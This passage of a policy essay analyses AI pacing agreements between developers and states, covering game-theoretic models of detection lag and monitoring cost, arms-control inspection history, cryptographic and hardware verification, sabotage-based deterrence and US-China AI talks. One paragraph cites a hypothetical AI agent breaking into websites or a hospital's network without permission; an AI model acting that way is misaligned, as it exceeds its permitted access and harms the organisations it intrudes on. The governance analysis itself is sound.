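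The gap would matter most for rivals that distrust each other deeply. They could try to cross it by moving directly from slow to very fast news, or they could raise trust, for example with the costly commitments and decision records that reveal a developer's intentions. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that if firms could resume after stopping, the threat to resume might support an earlier stop. They are still working on this case.

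### Why an agreement between states can run out of time

When two states agree to a pause, the time available to respond to a breach can shrink even if both comply. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower progresses mostly by absorbing the leader's ideas, but it has less to absorb as it gets closer. If the leader stopped and the follower kept going, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up rather than six.

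Now suppose both countries pause their capability research but keep adding chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips. The catch-up time is 12 months for a programme that starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months for one that starts a year later and 5.7 months for one that starts two years later. The leader has to discover the programme and restart its own research within that time, which is its *response window*.

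Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances and the other doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both would race without monitoring. If the leader detects a secret advance in time, it resumes advancing too, and the country that cheated gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

To deter the follower, the gamble on a secret advance must be worth no more than the 2.5 from complying. If q is the chance of being caught in time, that requires:

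q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, so q ≥ 0.32

A 32% chance of timely detection is therefore enough. With a 12-month window, monitors would need to find a secret programme in 31 months on average. With a shorter window, they must work faster to have the same chance, and in Gan's example the cost rises in proportion.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0, and won't pay more than that for monitoring.

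| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost per country | Is the agreement still worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.9 months. After that, monitors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

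Gan finds two ways to extend the agreement. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and monitors can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring instead costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

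Catch-up time falls in this model only because computing power keeps growing. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would therefore stop the fall, which seems more direct than paying for ever faster monitoring. The freeze would require a reliable count of chips, including those in undeclared data centres.

### What the months depend on

Gan's payoffs and monitoring cost are illustrative. The six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time and the danger of racing come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. If that window also shrank as compute grew, and a leader's breakout became decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement would last only until month 12.4. The shrinking window follows from the growth of compute, but the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty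 would last.

The assumption that governments care only about the average result is particularly generous to monitoring. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter such a government, but a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, which would hardly reassure the other country. If each government insisted on catching nine breakouts in ten, monitoring would cost about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what either gains from cooperating.

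Gan also makes an assumption that works in the opposite direction, which is that a country loses its position once the other passes its frozen capability. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If only finishing first mattered, the breakout would fail even without monitoring. Detection speed matters if a country could use a temporary lead to do something irreversible.

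The result also depends on how much the follower relies on the leader's ideas. In Gan's model, the follower does about as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, which may be low for China. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could never start at the baseline cost, though it could at half that cost.

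Greater danger makes firms more willing to pace in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but here it can weaken the leader's threat to restart the race. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with the scenario's own, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, when a race would be survivable enough, and the agreement would then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The follower is still tempted because Gan assumes the winner would greatly value control over the other country. A rival that feared its own breakout as much as the leader feared a race would need less deterrence.

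### How the three models differ

| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a party that stops resume? | Yes, at any time | No | Yes, but a secret programme can't turn back |
| What does the other side observe? | Deployed capability, after a fixed lag | A stop, after a random delay | A secret advance, if monitors find it |
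| Who responds, and how? | The other firm races | The other firm stops too | The other government restarts its programme |
| What harm does slow news do? | A cheat builds a permanent lead | A firm that stops first is exposed for longer | A cheat overtakes before the other side can act |

A pacing agreement between AI companies looks most like the situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because a developer can resume training at any time. Some steps, such as disbanding a research team or permanently giving up a data centre, are closer to the situation in *Racing to Ruin*. Fast news of those steps would help most, because the firm that takes them can't reverse them if nobody follows.

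In these models, monitors never report a breach that didn't happen. Real monitors make mistakes, and a rival that always responds to a reported breach by racing would also race in response to false reports. If a monthly check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years would be about 30%. Holm could ask for confirmation before acting, but that would lengthen the lag again.

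### Which measures shorten the lag?

METR's study of Anthropic shows that accurate work can still arrive late. Anthropic started arranging the study earlier in the year, according to ETV Bharat. METR had access from August 12 to October 29 and published on November 5, Infobae reports. If Anthropic had broken a pacing promise on the day METR's access began, its competitors would have waited 12 weeks for the report. Anthropic's own risk report was public in August, but METR later judged that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

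METR could have narrowed its estimate with more tasks, better elicitation and deeper access during the same 12 weeks, but competitors would not have heard any sooner. If an auditor visits once a year and publishes within 30 days, a breach at a random time goes unreported for about seven months on average. Visiting twice a year cuts that delay to about four months, while sending twice as many auditors on the same annual visit makes the findings more reliable but no faster.

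A more accurate measure can detect a gradual breach sooner because it needs fewer months of data. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was very uncertain, and a study that imprecise would take a long time to show that a developer had exceeded an agreed pace by a fifth.

METR's permanent team at Anthropic could shorten the lag considerably. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR is also the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers of access. It might hear of a change of plan within days. METR has a right to publish, but that right doesn't oblige it to warn competitors within a fixed time, and in the models the lag ends only when the rival learns of the breach. A pacing agreement could add such a duty and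 limit the warning to a few words, such as "the agreed pace has been exceeded", to avoid revealing how the developer exceeded it.

The access is also voluntary, as Tom's Guide points out, so a developer could end it just before breaking a promise. Ending it would warn competitors if they had agreed in advance to treat that as a breach.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* goes further and proposes opening internal models to rival developers' safety teams, and possibly to trusted outsiders such as METR. Rivals would then see new models without waiting for a report. The proposal could start as a regulation for US developers alone, though this would give up some of their lead over China.

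Automatic monitors on chips could do something similar between states, if they alerted both governments at once. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre long before it opens, but they give no early warning of a secret training run on chips that a country already has. Incident reports have short legal deadlines, but competitors see only anonymised yearly totals, so the deadlines don't help them learn of a breach sooner. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security that a state gives up by letting inspectors in.

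A fast warning is useful only to a rival that can act on it. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts until month 18.9 if the leader can restart at once, but only until month 14.8 if restarting takes a month and month 10.9 if it takes two. A developer that leases out its chips or disbands its training team is using one of the best ways to show good intentions, but it also slows its own response to a breach. Holm might be more willing to trust Tarn after such a step, but would also find it easier to cheat Tarn.

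## When does inspection endanger the party inspected?

Quick and thorough monitoring makes a promise of restraint easier to believe, but it can hurt the party being inspected. An inspector who checks that a developer has started no forbidden training run might also learn how to copy its models or disable its data centres. This problem helps explain why arms control is rare, and it is probably worse for AI than for missiles. Engineers have designed checks that would reveal only whether a developer had complied, but much of the equipment rival states would need to use them does not exist yet.

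### Enough access, but not too much

States often build weapons even when an agreement to limit them would leave both sides better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse such agreements because a rival's inspectors, while looking for banned weapons, would also see things that would help the rival win a war or an arms race. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, but in their view this is incomplete, because a state could let its rival's inspectors look wherever they liked.

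A workable agreement must therefore let inspectors see enough to deter the host from cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the agreement.

These requirements can conflict, as in this simplified version of the model with invented numbers. Suppose the host gains 6 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. If q is the chance of catching it, the host has no expected gain from cheating when 4q ≥ 6(1 − q), so deterring it requires a q of at least 60%. The host's rival gets 5 by keeping the agreement and 2 by attacking without help from inspections. An attack becomes more valuable to the rival as its inspectors see more.

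| How much inspection helps an attacker | Value of attacking | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection that is safe for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 60% | 100% |
| Somewhat | 2 + 4q | 60% | 75% |
| A lot | 2 + 6q | 60% | 50% |

In the middle row, any detection chance from 60% to 75% works. In the last row, no level of inspection works, because inspection good enough to deter the host from cheating would also tempt its rival to attack. The states could still reach an agreement if the rival's satellites and spies caught 60% of cheating on their own, because the rival would then need no inspectors.

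Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection never helped an attacker, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of a breach at once and could respond as well as if it had never signed. That may not hold for a developer that has given up chips or staff to show good faith, because it would be slower to respond.

### Palaces, battleships and missile silos

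Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing some inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff could learn how to get past his guards. Searches of his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, could also compromise his security because he lived there.

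Saddam had good reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Rivals could misread a developer's refusal to open its systems in the same way.

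Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, because factories could quickly switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain refused to admit any. Its stocks of war material had run so low that an inspection might have shown France, which relied on a British security guarantee, how little the guarantee was worth.

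During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites improved.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Safer inspections would have saved only part of that, because governments also had other reasons to refuse limits, including domestic politics and a wish for superiority. But the fear of inspectors is so plain in the British and American records that it must have mattered.

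### How INF and START limited what inspectors saw

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Satellites couldn't reliably monitor these missiles because they were small and their launchers could move at night, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

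Later in the decade, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged that the inspections would reveal enough. Soviet leaders dropped their objections, having concluded that inspections might embarrass their military but would hardly affect the balance of power.

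New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, applied a similar idea to warheads. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile, but the host could cover each one to hide its design. Inspectors could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was not a warhead. These methods protected secrets well, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation for political reasons in 2023, before they had resumed.

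### What an AI inspector could carry away

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting the inspected party's security to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, easy to confuse with civilian work and close to other secrets. AI development has most of these features. Inspectors can count warheads without seeing how they work, but to check what a training run did, they may need the code, the data and the model.

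| What an inspector might learn | Use to a thief | Use to a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run or adapt the model without paying to train it | Find weaknesses in systems that rely on the model |
| Algorithms | Train an equally good model with less compute | Corrupt the training in ways that staff might miss |
| Data centre layout | Copy the design | Find the power, cooling or network equipment whose loss would stop the most work |
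| Timing of a lead | Decide what is worth stealing, and when | Decide whether to strike before the lead becomes decisive |

Algorithms may be harder to protect than weights, because an inspector can remember them. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. To steal them, someone would have to carry out a drive or send the data over a network, and guards can watch for both.

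The timing of a lead is the hardest information to hide, since an inspector may have to reveal it to show that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace. Revealing it can hurt the host whether it shows strength or weakness. If Tarn is about to gain a decisive lead, a rival state might attack before that happens. If Tarn is weaker than everybody thought, its government is in the same position as Britain's in the 1930s.

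Governments can at least keep other secrets away from inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises states not to put AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. That would make data centres safer to inspect, but it would not protect the secrets inside the models.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want rivals to keep the ability to attack each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project. They might secretly degrade its training runs, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Rivals would have reason to do so whether they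 expected the project to escape control or to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers already face this threat.

The threat works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and recognise that it is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend making data centres transparent, building them far from cities, and clearly communicating the steps of escalation. They also say that technical fixes alone cannot solve the problems of monitoring rival projects and choosing thresholds for escalation.

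The proposal relies on rivals being able to hurt the host to keep the peace, although this vulnerability is usually the worry about inspection. But a floor plan helps rivals attack a state that complies as much as one that races to develop AI. A state would be wise to hand one over only if it expected its rivals to hold back for as long as it complied.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides but questions its stability. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. A state may not believe that a rival would bomb a nuclear power's data centres over a training run, and if the threat is real, a misunderstanding could start a war.

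Mistaken alarms are another danger. Suppose a state carries out 20 large training runs in a year, one of which is a bid for dominance. If its rival's intelligence services flag a dangerous run 90% of the time and an ordinary run 10% of the time, they will flag 0.9 dangerous runs and 1.9 ordinary ones on average, so about two alarms in three would be false. Better inspection would reduce the errors, but a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to scatter and hide its chips. Sabotage may also only delay a developer, who could start again from copies of its weights stored elsewhere.

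### Proving compliance and hiding the rest

Inspection would not help an attacker if it revealed only whether the inspected party was complying. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that comes close to this.

Suppose Tarn's government has promised that no training run will exceed an agreed size. Equipment in Tarn's data centres turns each block of data its chips process into a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The rival state receives the strings but can't recover the data from them. It picks some at random, and Tarn sends the matching data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the two states jointly built and guard. Computers there check the data against the strings to detect any alteration, then test whether the work obeyed the limit. Only the result leaves the building.

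The commitments could come from the AI chips or from separate equipment on the network. Chips would use a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of the processor that runs only approved code and signs a statement of what it ran. Both states can read the code beforehand, but Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate equipment can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the two states could make it together in an older factory or test it thoroughly.

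| Technique | What it proves | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The chip ran the agreed program | The data and the model | The chip's maker, its secret key and its physical protection | Available in some leading AI chips; piloted for safety tests |
| Cryptographic commitment | Data shown now is the data recorded earlier | The data, until a check | The equipment that made the record, and that it missed nothing | Established mathematics; untested across large AI data centres |
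| Jointly controlled equipment | Which data crossed the network, and whether samples obey the rules | The content, outside the neutral data centre | Their own inspections, and that no hidden connections exist | Pilots on a few racks; the neutral data centre is only a proposal |
| Yes-or-no report | The answer to one agreed question | Nearly everything else | The question and the program that answers it | The INF sensor is a precedent; for AI it depends on the other three |

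Enclaves are the most advanced of these. According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Those organisations had chosen to cooperate, and rival states would be much harder to satisfy. *zk-Agreements* (2025), which proposes enclaves for private contracts, assumes that nobody physically tampers with the chip. A state that suspects its rival of cheating can't assume that about chips in the rival's buildings.

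The same paper also uses cryptographic proofs that a hidden statement is true, but its method still needs an enclave to keep the private data hidden while a computer processes it. A purely mathematical proof of an entire frontier training run would probably take far more computing than the run.

Separate network equipment is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record all traffic into and out of a group of AI chips, so that the operator could later show it had run no undeclared work. The Amodo and Lucid Computing pilots use real hardware, but they are small.

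Yes-or-no reports can reveal more than they seem to. If the rival could ask whether Tarn's largest run exceeded a limit, then choose a new limit after each answer, ten answers would identify one of 1,024 possible sizes. An agreement should specify the questions and how often each side may ask them. Stealing a model this way would be infeasible, because a terabyte of weights would take eight trillion answers.

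A bare "no" is also hard to act on. Tarn could claim that the program had erred, and its rival would have no evidence to show anyone else. Harack and colleagues ask whether human inspectors should step in when the automatic result is ambiguous, but they would need to see some of the data that the scheme was meant to hide. Coe and Vaynman also discuss having a trusted third party look instead. Each side would then have to believe that the third party was impartial and that spies had not infiltrated it, as they did the inspectors in Iraq.

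The neutral data centre has a similar weakness, because data from both states' most valuable projects would pass through it. This would make it a top target for spies, and the host country might seize it.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could with five years of serious effort. They assume that developers can train across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly, both of which make verification harder. But their estimate depends on governments wanting to build a verification system.

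### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of the AI measures that the United States and China announced between September and November 2026 gives either side a right to inspect the other. On September 20 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls.

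Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also didn't specify which incidents would trigger a report or what each side would share.

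Even an incident report can reveal secrets. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using the channel might be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how it protects sensitive information. For example, if the US government admitted that an American agent had broken into a Chinese hospital's network, it would reveal what the agent could do, and the Chinese government's reply might reveal how weak the hospital's defences were.

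*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials who support AI safety talks said they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little.

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are relatively safe to share because a state can explain how it looks for dangerous abilities without revealing what it found.

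Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

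Promises to follow rules for AI-enabled weapons are among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues expect verification of these rules to remain limited even after five years of work, because inspectors would have to examine the weapons' software.

Formal limits on development look further away. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA. He may be right for now, but an incident channel requires each side to reveal very little, so its success or failure would be poor evidence of whether they could accept inspections.

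### Who gains power from inspection?

Whoever controls an inspection system can abuse it. A government with inspectors inside every domestic developer could pass one company's methods to another, or punish a company that refused its demands, as the Pentagon arguably did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Secrecy can concentrate power too, since a developer that nobody inspects could gain a decisive lead before anyone else had a say. The risk of abuse is therefore a better reason to limit what inspectors can see and pass on than to do without inspectors.

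Critics also worry that inspections protect large companies from smaller competitors. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 1% of a developer's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 25% if it earns $20 million. The revenue threshold in the American state laws largely avoids this problem. A threshold based on compute would work less well, because a small company can rent enough chips for one large training run.

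The limits that inspectors enforce could entrench incumbents much more than the cost of inspection would. If every developer had to stop at its present capability, a follower six months behind would stay six months behind, and newcomers might be shut out. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which would give it a particular reason to object. Setting the same absolute limit for everyone would let followers catch up, but the leader would have less reason to sign.

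Equipment that can switch chips off would concentrate power the most. For example, AI chips might stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed. Requiring both governments to approve each renewal would let either one shut down the other's computing by refusing, while requiring both to approve a shutdown would let a government that cheated block its own punishment. Equipment that can only report a breach avoids this choice, but each government must then find its own way to respond.
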